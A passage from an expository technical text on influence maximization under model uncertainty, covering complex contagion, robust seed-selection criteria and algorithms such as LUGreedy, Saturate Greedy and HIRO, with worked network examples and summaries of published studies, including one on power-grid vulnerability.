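Guilbeault and Centola then analysed records of a microfinance programme in 43 Indian villages, using thresholds they estimated for each village. The neighbours of households with high complex centrality were more likely to join. Villages with longer average complex paths, which indicate that reinforced spreading can reach further, also had more adoption. The rank correlation was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.69, so the strength of this relationship is very uncertain. The starting households were also not assigned at random, although the household result held after controlling for social and economic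 differences.

### Greedy selection without a first gain

The greedy algorithm can fail even when it uses the right rule. In the hubs-and-strip example with a threshold of two, every node on its own has a spread of 1, so the first step is a 52-way tie. If the algorithm breaks ties by number of edges, it picks a hub. No second node can then activate anything beyond itself, so the final spread is 2. If it breaks ties at random, it ends with a spread of 2 about 44% of the time and finds a pair that reaches all 30 nodes only about 4% of the time.

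Only 28 of the 1,326 possible pairs activate any other node. A program could check every pair in a network this small, but with a threshold of three it would have to check triples, and a network of 1,000 nodes has 166 million of them.

An algorithm can use community structure to choose which groups of nodes to try. Angell and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Don't Be Greedy*, divide a network into nested communities and decide how many trigger nodes to place in each. In simulations on real and artificial networks, their sets produced 7% more spread than greedy sets on average when the cascades were submodular, and 55% more when they were not. Both methods used the correct propagation rule, so an analyst who corrects the rule but keeps the greedy algorithm may still lose much of the gain.

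Guilbeault and Centola also report that complex centrality outperforms a greedy algorithm. By their description, though, that algorithm ranks nodes by how far each one spreads the contagion alone. With a fixed threshold of two or more contacts, no node can spread it alone, so all nodes tie and the algorithm is a weak baseline.

### Influence that varies between people

An analyst can also use the right kind of rule but ignore how influence varies from person to person. In *Social influence maximization under empirical influence models*, Aral and Dhillon (2018) gave each person separate scores for influence and susceptibility, and derived each edge's strength from one person's influence and the other's susceptibility. Eight versions of this model differ in whether influential people tend to know each other, whether susceptible people tend to know each other, and whether influential people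 tend to be susceptible themselves.

Aral and Dhillon chose trigger nodes on six real and six artificial networks. For each network, they picked one set of 100 nodes using the diffusion model they treated as true and another set of 100 using a common simplification of it. The two sets shared 19.8% of their nodes on average, and the set picked with the simplified model produced 21.7% less spread.

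| Simplification | Shared nodes | Lost spread |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, 0.1 on every edge | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Independent cascade, random scores | 11% | 17.2% |
| Linear threshold, weights of 1 divided by in-degree | 32% | 23.1% |
| Linear threshold, random scores | 21% | 34.0% |

The linear threshold sets shared more nodes with the right sets but lost more spread, which is another reason not to judge a set by its overlap with the best one. Aral and Dhillon attribute the greater overlap to the thresholds, which they drew uniformly between 0 and 1 in every version to keep the spread submodular. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a wrong pattern of edge strengths, and the 21.7% doesn't estimate the loss from a wrong propagation rule. In the hubs-and-strip example, a wrong rule loses 28 of 30 nodes, or 93%. The true models were also simulated, so neither figure measures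 the loss in a real campaign.

Even under the same propagation rule, the best sets contained people with fewer contacts than the people in sets chosen under constant or inverse-degree edge strengths. Their contacts were also more closely connected to each other.

### Substations and power flow

Many network studies replace the well-known physics of power grids with a simpler rule. One common rule passes the load of a failed substation to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, the current redistributes across the remaining network according to Kirchhoff's laws. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give a small example in which power flows through more distant nodes and one neighbour of the failed node ends up carrying none. A failure can therefore relieve a neighbour, whereas in the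 standard cascade models it can only push the neighbour closer to failure.

Two earlier studies used similar data on the North American grid but reached opposite conclusions. One found that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures, while the other found that the danger lay in attacks on heavily loaded ones. Hines and colleagues simulated the removal of up to ten nodes in 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and in a standard 300-node test network. They removed nodes at random or in order of their number of links, the power they carried (highest first or lowest first), or the number of shortest paths through them. They assessed the damage in three ways.

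| Measure of damage | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|
| Average distance between nodes | Nodes on the most shortest paths |
| Share of generators that nodes can no longer reach | Nodes with the most links |
| Blackout size in a power-flow model | Nodes that carry the most power |

In the power-flow model, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. This contradicts the claim about lightly loaded nodes, although the study that made that claim defined load differently.

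Loss of generator access predicted the size of individual blackouts poorly. The correlation between the two was 0.48 over all simulations, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for attacks on nodes that lie on many shortest paths to 0.62 for attacks on nodes with many links. Many disturbances that reduced generator access by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts.

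These results do not isolate the effect of the propagation rule, because the distance and access measures include no cascade. Hines and colleagues also took the top ten nodes from each ranking rather than searching for the most damaging ten, so another set might push the damage above 72%. The power-flow model is also an approximation. The measures agreed better on broader questions, and targeted attacks did more damage than random failures by all three. Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting substations with high power flow, many links or many shortest paths is probably cost-effective. This advice is useful to an operator who can afford to protect all of them.

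### When sets transfer between models

He and Kempe found a case in which the choice of model mattered little. In their work on robust influence maximization, He and Kempe used a network of the 500 most active users in MemeTracker, a record of phrases spreading among blogs and news sites. They chose ten trigger nodes, and in some runs up to twenty, to do well under three models:

- an independent cascade with probability 0.1 on every edge;
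- a linear threshold model in which each edge has a weight of 1 divided by the in-degree of the node it enters;
- a continuous-time cascade in which each edge has a random, exponentially distributed delay with parameter 0.1, and only activations within one unit of time count.

All three of He and Kempe's selection methods did well. One optimises for each model separately and keeps the set with the best worst-case result, so at least one set tailored to a single model also did well under the other two. He and Kempe attribute this to the "high similarity" of the models. They give a similar explanation for another test, in which sets did well across ten versions of the network inferred under different assumptions about delays.

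Some of that similarity came from the settings. If the delay parameter is a rate, the chance that activation crosses an edge within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, close to the 10% in the independent cascade. The two models differ more over longer paths, because two delays in a row must together fit into the same unit of time. But with probabilities this low, a node's direct contacts contribute most of its spread unless the network is very dense.

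The linear threshold model can give activation probabilities close to those of the independent cascade model. Spaeh and colleagues describe both as special cases of a general threshold model, in which a node's probability of activating is a function of its active neighbours. For a node with ten in-neighbours, one active neighbour gives a probability of 0.1 in both models. Two give 0.19 under independent cascades and 0.20 under linear thresholds, and three give 0.27 and 0.30. The gap can be much wider at other in-degrees.

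All three models also ran on the same network, so a node with many outgoing edges had an advantage in each of them. He and Kempe assume throughout that spread is submodular, which their positive results require. This excludes the strict two-contact rule. Their test shows that a set can transfer between submodular models with similar settings on one network, but it cannot show what happens when nodes trigger spread only in combination. Agreement between assumed models is also weak evidence that any of them is right, as with the Flickr sets of Goyal and colleagues.

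He and Kempe leave open which kinds of network would separate the models, and the hubs-and-strip network is one. With a probability of 0.1 on every edge, the two hubs are the best pair, with a spread of 4. With threshold weights of 1 divided by in-degree, the best pair is one hub and strip node 1, which reach 41 nodes, while the two hubs reach 22. Choosing the hub and strip node 1 loses 19% of the attainable spread if cascades are independent, and choosing the two hubs loses 46% if the threshold model is right. If a node needs two active contacts to activate, neither pair activates any other node.

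## Criteria for choosing a set under uncertainty

An analyst of the hubs-and-strip network who can't tell whether independent cascades or linear thresholds apply has to decide whether to maximize the guaranteed number of nodes or the guaranteed share of the best attainable spread. The two hubs guarantee more nodes (4, against 3.2 for one hub and strip node 1), but one hub and strip node 1 guarantee a larger share (81%, against 54% for the two hubs).

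### Four criteria

Let Θ be the uncertainty set, the collection of models that the analyst holds to be possible. For each model θ in Θ, let σ_θ(S) be the spread of S under that model and OPT_θ the best spread that any k nodes can achieve under it. Four criteria are in common use:

- **Worst-case spread:** choose the set with the highest min_θ σ_θ(S).
- **Robust ratio:** choose the set with the highest min_θ σ_θ(S) / OPT_θ.
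- **Maximum regret:** choose the set with the lowest max_θ [OPT_θ − σ_θ(S)].
- **Average spread:** give each model a prior probability π(θ) and choose the set with the highest Σ_θ π(θ) σ_θ(S).

These definitions treat low spread as the bad outcome, which suits a marketer better than someone looking for dangerous failures.

The ratio and regret both compare a set with the best one for each model, but they can rank sets differently because regret is a difference in nodes reached, while the ratio is a share of the best set's reach. Suppose set X reaches 1 node under one model and 1,000 under another, while set Y reaches 4 and 900. If these are the only candidates, Y has the higher worst-case ratio (0.9 against 0.25), but X has the lower worst-case regret (3 nodes against 100).

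Three papers titled *Robust Influence Maximization* appeared in 2016. Two of them, one by He and Kempe and one by Wei Chen, Lin and colleagues, maximised the robust ratio. The third, by Lowalekar, Varakantham and Kumar, minimised the maximum regret.

### Three uncertainty sets

The simplest uncertainty set gives each edge e its own interval, from l_e to r_e. The edge's true probability can lie anywhere in that interval, regardless of the probabilities of other edges. Wei Chen and colleagues take the endpoints from statistical confidence intervals.

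The models in a finite list can differ in their propagation rules as well as their probabilities. He and Kempe built one such list from Twitter, with a separate retweet network for each of five topics, including the Haiti earthquake and US politics. A user's influence varied with the topic, and an analyst would not know which network applied to a new topic.

In the third kind of set, the edge probabilities all depend on a shared parameter. In the simplest case, every edge has the same unknown probability p. *Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (Kalimeris, Kaplun and Singer, 2019) describes each edge by features of the two people it joins, such as their ages or numbers of links. One vector θ, the hyperparameter, then determines every edge's probability, for example through the logistic formula p_e = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x_e)), where x_e is the edge's list of features. The analyst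 knows only the range of θ. *Hyperparametric Robust and Dynamic Influence Maximization* (Saha, Cautis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of set for networks that change over time.

### The criteria in the star-and-tree example

Suppose p lies between 0.05 and 0.3 in the star-and-tree example, and the task is to choose one node. The hub's spread is 1 + 10p and the root's is 1 + 5p + 40p². The average in the table uses a uniform prior. In the shared case, a single draw applies to all edges, while in the other case each edge has its own draw.

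| Criterion | Hub, shared p | Root, shared p | Hub, separate intervals | Root, separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case spread | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Robust ratio | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Maximum regret | 2.10 | 0.16 | 4.60 | 2.65 |
| Average spread | 2.75 | 3.31 | 2.75 | 3.10 |

Worst-case spread picks the hub, and every other criterion picks the root. No other node does best under any of them.

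With a shared p, the root's reach is never more than 10% below the best node's, because the hub's lead is small whenever it reaches more nodes than the root. With separate intervals, the star's edges can all be at 0.3 while the tree's are all at 0.05. The root then reaches 1.35 nodes and the hub 4, which gives the ratio of 0.34. If these probabilities are swapped, the hub reaches 1.5 nodes and the root 6.1.

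### Where the worst case lies

When each edge's probability can vary independently within its own interval, every set has its lowest spread with all probabilities at their lower ends, since raising a probability never reduces spread. As Kalimeris and colleagues point out, the robust problem then reduces to ordinary influence maximization at those lowest probabilities.

The upper ends of the intervals therefore have no effect on the choice. If the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.9, the criterion would still pick the hub, although at p = 0.9 the root would reach 37.9 nodes and the hub only 10. On real networks, the criterion can lead to the most damaging mistake in the experiments of Erkol and colleagues, which was assuming a probability below the critical value when the true one was above it.

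The argument is longer for the ratio and regret because the best attainable spread also changes with the probabilities. For the ratio, He and Kempe proved that the worst case still has every edge's probability at one end of its interval, and Lowalekar and colleagues proved the same for regret. The argument for independent cascades proceeds one edge at a time.

1. Fix the probabilities of all other edges, and let x be the probability of the remaining one. The spread of S has one value if that edge is live and another if it is not. Its average is therefore a straight line in x.
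2. OPT is the highest of many such lines, one for each possible set, so its graph is convex: its slope never decreases as x grows.
3. Regret is OPT minus a straight line, so it is convex too. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends.
4. The ratio is at least c wherever OPT − σ(S)/c is at most 0. This is again a convex function, so the values of x that satisfy the condition form a single interval. The ratio therefore cannot dip in the middle and recover, and its lowest value is at an end.
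5. Move each edge in turn to whichever end is worse for S. No move helps S, and at the end every edge is at one of its limits.

He and Kempe note that nearly the same proof works for the linear threshold model, but they did not know whether the result extends to continuous-time cascades. The lemma reduces infinitely many models to a finite number, which is still far too large to check one by one. The star-and-tree network has 55 edges, which give 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, combinations of ends.

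With a shared parameter p, all the edge probabilities change together, so the spread is no longer linear in p. When the hub has the larger spread, the root's regret is 5p − 40p², which peaks at 0.156 when p = 0.0625. The root's regret is 0.15 and 0 at the ends of the range, so checking only the ends causes little error here. It would be more misleading to check only the ends if p ranged from 0 to 0.125, because the hub and the root have equal spread at both values and an analyst would conclude that neither node had any regret.

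The worst-case ratio can also occur inside the range of p rather than at an end. The root's ratio to the hub is lowest at exactly p = 0.05, which is the lower end of the range in the table. If the range started at 0.02, the ratio would be 0.93 at that end and fall to 0.90 at 0.05.

Finding the worst-case spread can require a search over parameter values when the shared parameter raises some probabilities and lowers others. Suppose the probabilities in the star and the tree always sum to 0.35, with each between 0.05 and 0.3. The hub and the root together then reach at least 5.3 nodes, because a lower probability in one part of the network means a higher probability in the other. If the two probabilities vary independently over that range, both can be 0.05 at once, and the minimum falls to 2.85.

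### Guaranteed spread or closeness to the best

Kalimeris and colleagues argue that the robust ratio is the wrong objective. They prove that the set with the best ratio can have a worst-case spread √n times lower than another set's, where n is the number of nodes. Saha and colleagues repeat the objection. For example, suppose node v reaches 100 nodes under each of two models, while node u reaches 1 under model A and 10,100 under model B. The robust ratio is 1/100 for u and slightly lower, 100/10,100, for v. Maximizing the ratio therefore selects u, which guarantees a spread of only 1 node, while maximizing worst-case spread selects v, which guarantees 100.

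This shows that the criteria can disagree badly, but not that worst-case spread is the better one. Choosing v instead of u reaches 99 more nodes under model A but 10,000 fewer under model B, so u has the higher average spread if the planner gives model B more than about a 1% chance. A planner who must reach some minimum number of people has reason to choose v.

Worst-case spread also can't distinguish between sets once the uncertainty set contains a model in which nothing spreads. If the analyst adds a rule that requires three active contacts to the hubs-and-strip example, every pair has a worst-case spread of 2. All pairs are equally good under this rule, so it doesn't change any pair's worst-case ratio or maximum regret. One hub and strip node 1 still rank above the two hubs by both criteria.

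Regret also differs from the error in a set's own forecast. Lowalekar and colleagues describe the largest forecast error of a chosen set as an upper bound on its regret, but regret can exceed that error because it also depends on how much better another set might have done. In the star-and-tree network, with an estimate of 0.1 on every edge and an error of up to 50%, the hub's forecast is 2.0 and its true spread is between 1.5 and 2.5, so the forecast is off by at most 0.5. But if the true values are 0.05 in the star and 0.15 in the tree, the root reaches 2.65 and the hub 1.5, so choosing the hub gives a regret of 1.15.

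Their experiments are more encouraging for ordinary methods. They chose sets greedily using estimated probabilities of 0.01 to 0.1 and allowed for errors of 10% to 50%. By their measure, the greedy sets came within 30% of the regret-optimal set even at the larger errors. A small gap means that accounting for the intervals would have gained little, although both sets could still have large regret.

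### Worst cases or a prior

He and Kempe considered averaging over a prior but rejected it, arguing in part that a worst-case guarantee holds whatever the distribution of errors. This is true for any model inside the uncertainty set, but a stronger guarantee may come with a lower average, as it does for the hub in the table.

Their main objection is that an analyst would have to infer the prior from the same sparse, noisy data that made the model uncertain. A wrong prior could lead to a very poor set, and guarding against that would require robustness over the prior's parameters. The star-and-tree example partly supports this. Suppose p is either 0.05 or 0.3 for all edges. The root has a higher average than the hub if the chance that p is 0.3 exceeds 1 in 15. An analyst who puts that chance at 5% when it is really 50% picks the hub and loses almost one node on average. An analyst who puts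 it at 50% when it is really 5% picks the root and loses only 0.04 nodes. Confusing 10% with 50% has no effect, because the root is the better choice at both values.

But replacing a prior with an interval does not remove the problem of misestimation, because the interval has to come from the same data and the choice of trigger set can be just as sensitive to its limits. With a shared p, the worst-case spread criterion switches from the hub to the root if the interval's lower end rises above 0.125. The robust ratio switches from the root to the hub if the upper end falls below 0.17, and the average under a uniform prior does so below 0.18.

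He and Kempe also assume that correlations between errors are too hard to learn from poor data. This assumption is weaker when a few shared parameters can describe those correlations. Kalimeris and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of this kind predicted the spread of information on Facebook well. They use the shared parameters to define a worst case, but an analyst could instead put a prior on them, which would require estimating far fewer quantities than a prior on every edge.

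The probability of the errors that worst-case methods assume depends on how the errors are correlated. This matters because critics object that such errors are too unlikely to plan for. The root's ratio of 0.34 requires all ten star edges to be at 0.3 and all 45 tree edges at 0.05. If each edge were equally likely to be at either end, independently of the others, this would happen once in 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases. If one error affected the whole star and another the whole tree, it would happen once in four. He and Kempe expect errors to be shared across edges in this way.

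A pessimistic criterion can also be of little help in choosing a set. Wei Chen and colleagues show that on some networks of n nodes even the best robust ratio is only of the order of log n / √n. When n is large, every set therefore has a ratio near zero, and an analyst would gain more from better data than from choosing better among these sets.

### Between the average and the worst case

One compromise is to limit the combined error across all edges. He and Kempe point out that their worst cases rely on each edge being free to take any value in its interval. If the total error or the sum of squared errors is limited, the worst case need not put every edge at an endpoint of its interval. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) applies similar ideas to a model of opinion formation, with a budget for the total noise or an ellipsoid that limits correlated errors jointly. The analyst still has to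 choose the size of the budget.

A tail average keeps the prior but averages only the worst share α of the outcomes. The measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value-at-risk, and Zhou and Tokekar (2018) apply it to choosing sets in *An Approximation Algorithm for Risk-averse Submodular Optimization*. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Suppose all edges share the same p, which is uniform between 0.05 and 0.3. Over the lowest fifth of that range, the hub averages 1.75 and the root 1.61. The root overtakes the hub once α exceeds about 0.51, so a moderately cautious analyst would still choose the hub.

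*Portfolio Optimization for Influence Spread* (Ohsaka and Yoshida, 2017) applies a tail average to cascade sizes. This guards against a different risk, that a cascade will be small by chance even when the analyst knows every probability exactly. Guarding against a wrong model requires applying the tail average to the possible models as well.

Distributional robustness takes the worst case over probability distributions rather than over individual models. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) studies the case where an analyst has only a limited sample of possible spread functions. Choosing the set with the best total over the sample does not account for that set's average under the true distribution. The robust version chooses the set with the highest worst-case average over distributions close to the sample. This partly answers He and Kempe's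 objection, because the prior no longer has to be exact. In the two-value example, an analyst who knows only that the chance of p = 0.3 is between 10% and 50% can choose the root, which has the higher average for every prior in that range.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation Robust Influence Maximization*, apply distributional robustness to the coin flips themselves. They assume that the analyst knows each edge's probability but not how the edges depend on one another, and they take the worst joint distribution. A node's probability of activation is then

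max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_e)),

where the sum runs over the edges of the path from the trigger set that gives the highest value. For one step this is p, as before. For two steps it is 2p − 1, or 0 when p is below 1/2, because in the worst case the second edge is never live when the first one is.

In the star-and-tree example, this removes the root's advantage at low probabilities. At p = 0.3, the root's spread falls from 6.1 to 2.5, while the hub's stays at 4. The root overtakes the hub only when p exceeds 0.53, compared with 0.125 under independence. A shared error in p instead raises the root's average spread. An analyst who suspects that edges are dependent therefore needs to know the direction of the dependence.

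## Algorithms for robust sets and their limits

An analyst can work out every criterion by hand for the star-and-tree example, but not for a network of thousands of nodes. Even computing the robust ratio of one trigger set is hard there, because the ratio depends on the best attainable spread under each model, which is NP-hard to compute. Wei Chen and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a ratio above 1 − 1/e is also NP-hard, since ordinary influence maximization is the special case in which every interval has zero width. Practical algorithms usually also give up either the limit of k nodes or any guarantee that holds before the run.

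### Greedy selection at both ends of the intervals

LUGreedy, short for lower-upper greedy, is an algorithm by Wei Chen and colleagues for uncertainty sets in which each edge has its own interval.

1. Run the greedy algorithm with every edge at its lowest probability. Call the result L.
2. Run it again with every edge at its highest probability. Call the result U.
3. Compare the spreads of L and U at the lowest probabilities, and keep the set with the larger one.

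The chosen set S comes with a lower bound on its robust ratio. As before, σ⁻ and σ⁺ are the spreads with all edges at their lowest and highest probabilities. Whatever the true probabilities are, S reaches at least σ⁻(S) nodes. The best set cannot reach more than it would with every edge at its highest probability, and the greedy set U achieves at least 1 − 1/e of that maximum. The best attainable spread is therefore at most σ⁺(U) / (1 − 1/e), which gives

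robust ratio of S ≥ (1 − 1/e) · α, where α = σ⁻(S) / σ⁺(U).

An analyst can estimate α by simulation once the algorithm has finished, without searching through the models in between.

In the star-and-tree example with separate intervals from 0.05 to 0.3 and one node to choose, L is the hub and U is the root. At the lowest probabilities the hub reaches 1.5 nodes and the root 1.35, so LUGreedy selects the hub, with α = 1.5/6.1 = 0.25. Greedy selection of a single node is exact, so the factor 1 − 1/e is unnecessary here, and 0.25 is the hub's actual robust ratio. The root, the candidate LUGreedy rejected, has a higher robust ratio of 0.34.

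The cause is the last step, which compares L and U only at the lowest probabilities. The algorithm chose L for its large spread at those probabilities, so it returns U only if the greedy search for L missed a better set. In practice, LUGreedy therefore maximizes worst-case spread, and α gives a lower bound on the robust ratio of the set it returns. Wei Chen and colleagues keep U as a candidate mainly because a later proof needs it.

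The bound can also be much too low. If the star were the whole network, the hub would be the best node at every probability and its robust ratio would be 1. But α would be 1.5/4 = 0.375, because it compares the hub at the lowest probabilities with the same hub at the highest. The bound is tight when equally good sets exist elsewhere in the network. Wei Chen and colleagues give the example of 2k identical stars, where an algorithm can choose only k hubs. Whichever hubs it chooses, their stars could all have the lowest probabilities and the others the highest.

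They tested LUGreedy with 50 trigger nodes on two influence networks from Flixster and on a co-authorship network of 15,233 physicists. As the intervals widened from 0 to 0.1, α fell steeply. The Flixster probabilities came from an average of 318 observations per edge, which left intervals almost 0.3 wide. To see whether the low values of α came only from a loose bound, they looked for probabilities unfavourable to the chosen set. They gave edges their lowest probabilities if cascades from the chosen set often crossed them, and gave all other edges their highest. They then compared the chosen set with a new one selected for those probabilities. Any such comparison gives an upper bound on the robust ratio.

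| Flixster network | Average interval width | Robust ratio at least | Robust ratio at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Two topics mixed | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The tests replaced the greedy algorithm with a faster approximate one, so the lower limits depend on an extra assumption. The upper limits don't need that assumption, and they show that the chosen sets could fall far short of the best. Nobody knows whether other sets would have had much higher ratios. LUGreedy also gained little over ordinary greedy selection using the true probabilities. At the lowest probabilities, the sets from ordinary greedy selection did only 1% to 6% worse on average.

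### Narrow intervals and randomized choices

On some networks, no algorithm can find a set with a good robust ratio. Wei Chen and colleagues use the two-clique argument to prove that intervals about 1/n wide can force the best robust ratio down to the order of log n / n. In a network of a million nodes, those intervals can be narrower than one millionth, but the edge probabilities in the example are only about 2/n, so the intervals still allow a relative error of about 20%.

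An analyst could toss a coin to choose between the two cliques and get about half the attainable spread on average. The researchers rule out this remedy with a network of √n separate cliques of √n nodes each. Whatever probabilities the analyst uses, at least one clique is chosen with probability at most 1/√n. In the worst case, that clique is the only one above its percolation threshold. The average ratio is then on the order of log n / √n, or around 1% for a million nodes, ignoring constant factors.

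### Why the minimum over models defeats greedy selection

When the uncertainty set is a finite list of models, the obvious method is to repeatedly add the node that raises the robust ratio most. He and Kempe show that this method can perform very badly. In the smallest version of their example, nodes x₁ and x₂ both have edges to the same 100 nodes. Under model 1 only the edges from x₁ work, and under model 2 only those from x₂. Two other nodes, u₁ and u₂, each activate one separate node under both models. All working edges have probability 1, and the task is to choose two nodes.

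| Trigger set | Spread under model 1 | Spread under model 2 | Robust ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 102 | 102 | 0.990 |
| u₁ and u₂ | 4 | 4 | 0.039 |
| x₁ and u₁ | 103 | 3 | 0.029 |

A greedy search on the robust ratio starts with u₁ because it reaches two nodes under both models, while x₁ reaches only itself under model 2. It then adds u₂ for the same reason. Optimizing for each model separately and keeping the best result does no better, because each search picks one x node and one u node. He and Kempe's runs gave 0.985 for the robust algorithm described below, and 0.038 and 0.029 for these two methods.

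The spread is submodular under each model, but the minimum of the two spreads is not. Adding x₂ to the empty set raises this minimum by 1, while adding it to {x₁} raises it by 101. Complex contagion creates the same difficulty when two nodes are valuable only together. Here both models are simple contagions, and the difficulty comes from the analyst's uncertainty about which one is correct.

### Saturate Greedy

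He and Kempe replace the minimum with a sum that greedy selection can handle. Their algorithm, Saturate Greedy, adapts one by Krause and colleagues. It first runs an ordinary greedy search under each of the N models to get a reference spread. Let r_θ(S) be the spread of S under model θ divided by the reference for that model. For a target ratio c, define

H_c(S) = Σ_θ min(c, r_θ(S)).

No model can contribute more than c, so a high ratio under one model cannot make up for a low ratio under another. The sum H_c reaches Nc only if every model reaches c. Capping a monotone, submodular function preserves both properties, and so does adding such functions. Finding a small set that brings H_c up to Nc is therefore a version of the target-spread problem, for which greedy selection has a guarantee. The algorithm searches for the highest c it can reach, to a chosen precision γ.

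1. Start with a range from 0 to 1 for c, and try the midpoint.
2. Add nodes greedily, by their gain in H_c, until the sum is within cγ/3 of Nc.
3. If this takes more than βk nodes, where β is a fixed factor given below, no k nodes can reach c. Lower the top of the range to c.
4. Otherwise, keep the set and raise the bottom of the range to c(1 − γ/3).
5. Repeat with the new midpoint until the range is narrower than γ.

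With c = 0.9 in the example above, x₁ adds 0.9 under model 1 and about 0.01 under model 2, while u₁ adds about 0.02 under each, so the algorithm takes x₁ first. The contribution from model 1 has then reached its cap, so x₂ adds the most in the next step and completes the set.

The result has a robust ratio of at least (1 − 1/e)ρ\* − γ, where ρ\* is the best ratio that k nodes can achieve. The factor 1 − 1/e appears because the reference spreads are themselves greedy results and may be up to 37% too low. The size of the set can be as much as βk, with

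β = 1 + ln N + ln(3/γ).

This is the bound 1 + ln(η/ε) for the target-spread problem, with a target η of Nc and a shortfall ε of cγ/3.

### The price in extra nodes

With 12 models and γ = 0.1, β is about 6.9. A firm with fifty free samples would need up to 344 to be sure of the guarantee. It could instead run the algorithm with k = 7 and stay within its fifty samples, but the guarantee would then be relative only to the best seven-node set.

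For a short list of models, taking the union of the greedy sets for each model is simpler than Saturate Greedy and has a better guarantee. With N models, the union contains at most Nk nodes and achieves at least 63% of the best spread under each model. For five models, the limit is 5k nodes, compared with 6.0k for Saturate Greedy at γ = 0.1. Saturate Greedy has the smaller limit only when there are seven or more models.

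Some extra nodes are unavoidable in the worst case. He and Kempe prove that, for any fixed δ and ε above 0, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm limited to (1 − δ) ln N · k nodes can guarantee even a fraction of the order of 1/n^(1−ε) of the best robust ratio. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing k groups from a list so that every item is in at least one chosen group.

1. Create a node for each group and a large block of nodes for each item.
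2. Create one model for each item. Under the model for item i, every group that contains i activates the whole block for i with certainty, and no other edges exist.
3. If the chosen groups cover all items, the corresponding trigger set activates a full block under every model, so its robust ratio is 1.
4. If they leave out item i, nothing spreads under the model for i, and the ratio is close to 0.

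An algorithm that could achieve even a small fraction of the best ratio would therefore determine whether k groups are enough. Dinur and Steurer proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish this case from one where every cover needs at least (1 − δ) ln N times as many groups. A similar construction works for separate intervals, where the required factor is a small constant times ln n. Neither construction applies directly to the linear threshold model, because both rely on many edges of probability 1 into the same node.

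With separate intervals, the list of models is also too long for Saturate Greedy. The star-and-tree network has 2⁵⁵ combinations of interval ends, so β would be about 42 in a network of 57 nodes. Wei Chen and colleagues conclude that the method suits only short lists of models.

### Saturate Greedy on real networks

In experiments, He and Kempe needed far fewer extra nodes. They tested their Twitter topic networks with the 100 and the 250 most active users. They also built monthly networks of links among 2,000 and 5,000 blogs and news sites over six months. The number k ranged from 10 for the smallest networks to 100 for the largest.

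With 1.5k nodes, all three methods (Saturate Greedy and the two shortcuts that fail in the example) reached a robust ratio of at least 1, meaning that under every topic or month they did at least as well as k nodes chosen with full knowledge of that network. The guarantee at γ = 0.1 would have allowed about 6k nodes. With exactly k nodes, Saturate Greedy did only slightly better than the other two. He and Kempe infer that the same users and sites tend to be influential across topics and months. The Twitter tests were also easy in that k was 8% to 10% of all users.

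The selected nodes show how Saturate Greedy hedges across topics. On the 250-user network, the set chosen for the Iran topic alone included users from two outlying groups that were dense only in some of the networks. Saturate Greedy chose more nodes from the core, which stayed well connected across topics. The set chosen for the climate topic alone lay entirely in the core, whereas Saturate Greedy also chose a few nodes from the outer groups that mattered for other topics.

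When the intervals were wide enough to allow every edge probability an error of up to 100%, Saturate Greedy beat both shortcuts more clearly than it had on the topic and time networks. He and Kempe tested this on a network of 500 MemeTracker users and a co-authorship network of computer scientists. From the huge number of possible combinations of edge values, they used twelve models. One had every edge at its lowest value, one had every edge at its highest, and the other ten set each edge to one end or the other at random. They chose 20 nodes with no extras.

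This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. At an error of 100%, the all-low model sets every probability to 0, so nothing spreads and every set of 20 nodes has a ratio of 1. The ten random models each remove about half the edges and double the probabilities of the rest. Independent draws like these almost never produce the worst case, in which probabilities are low around the chosen nodes and high elsewhere. He and Kempe acknowledge that they evaluated the sets only on the sampled models, and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find the worst probabilities for a given set.

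With such an algorithm, the analyst could search better by alternating between choosing a set for the models found so far and adding the model that is worst for that set. According to He and Kempe, Lowalekar and colleagues use a heuristic based on this idea to minimize regret, but it has no approximation guarantee. Speed is less of an obstacle. In tests with up to 4,096 nodes and 25 models, Saturate Greedy took about ten times as long as the shortcuts, and its running time grew in proportion to both the size and the number of networks.

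### Searching over shared parameters

Lists of models become manageable again when a few shared parameters determine all the edge probabilities. The HIRO algorithm by Kalimeris and colleagues looks for the set with the highest worst-case spread over a range of the parameter vector θ. It first randomly samples values of θ and treats them as a finite list of models.

This is reasonable because similar parameters give similar spreads. For the usual formulas, including the logistic one, changing θ by a total of ε changes each edge probability by at most ε. Raising one edge's probability by ε adds at most εn nodes to the spread of any set, so raising all m edge probabilities by ε adds at most εnm. If the sample is dense enough, every possible θ is therefore close to a sampled value that gives nearly the same spreads.

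HIRO then proceeds in rounds.

1. Give all sampled models equal weight.
2. Run a greedy search for the set with the highest weighted average spread.
3. Raise the weight of the models under which the sets found so far have done badly, and lower the others.
4. Repeat for T rounds, then return one of the T sets at random.

Suppose that in the star-and-tree example, either the star's edges transmit with probability 0.05 and the tree's with probability 0.3, or the other way round. The hub reaches an average of 1.5 nodes in the first case and 4 in the second, while the root reaches 6.1 and 1.35. With equal weights on the two cases, the search picks the root. The second case then gains weight over the rounds, and the search switches to the hub once that weight exceeds 0.63. Choosing at random, with the hub picked about 65% of the time and the root otherwise, reaches an average of 3.1 nodes in either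 case, whereas neither node alone can guarantee an average above 1.5.

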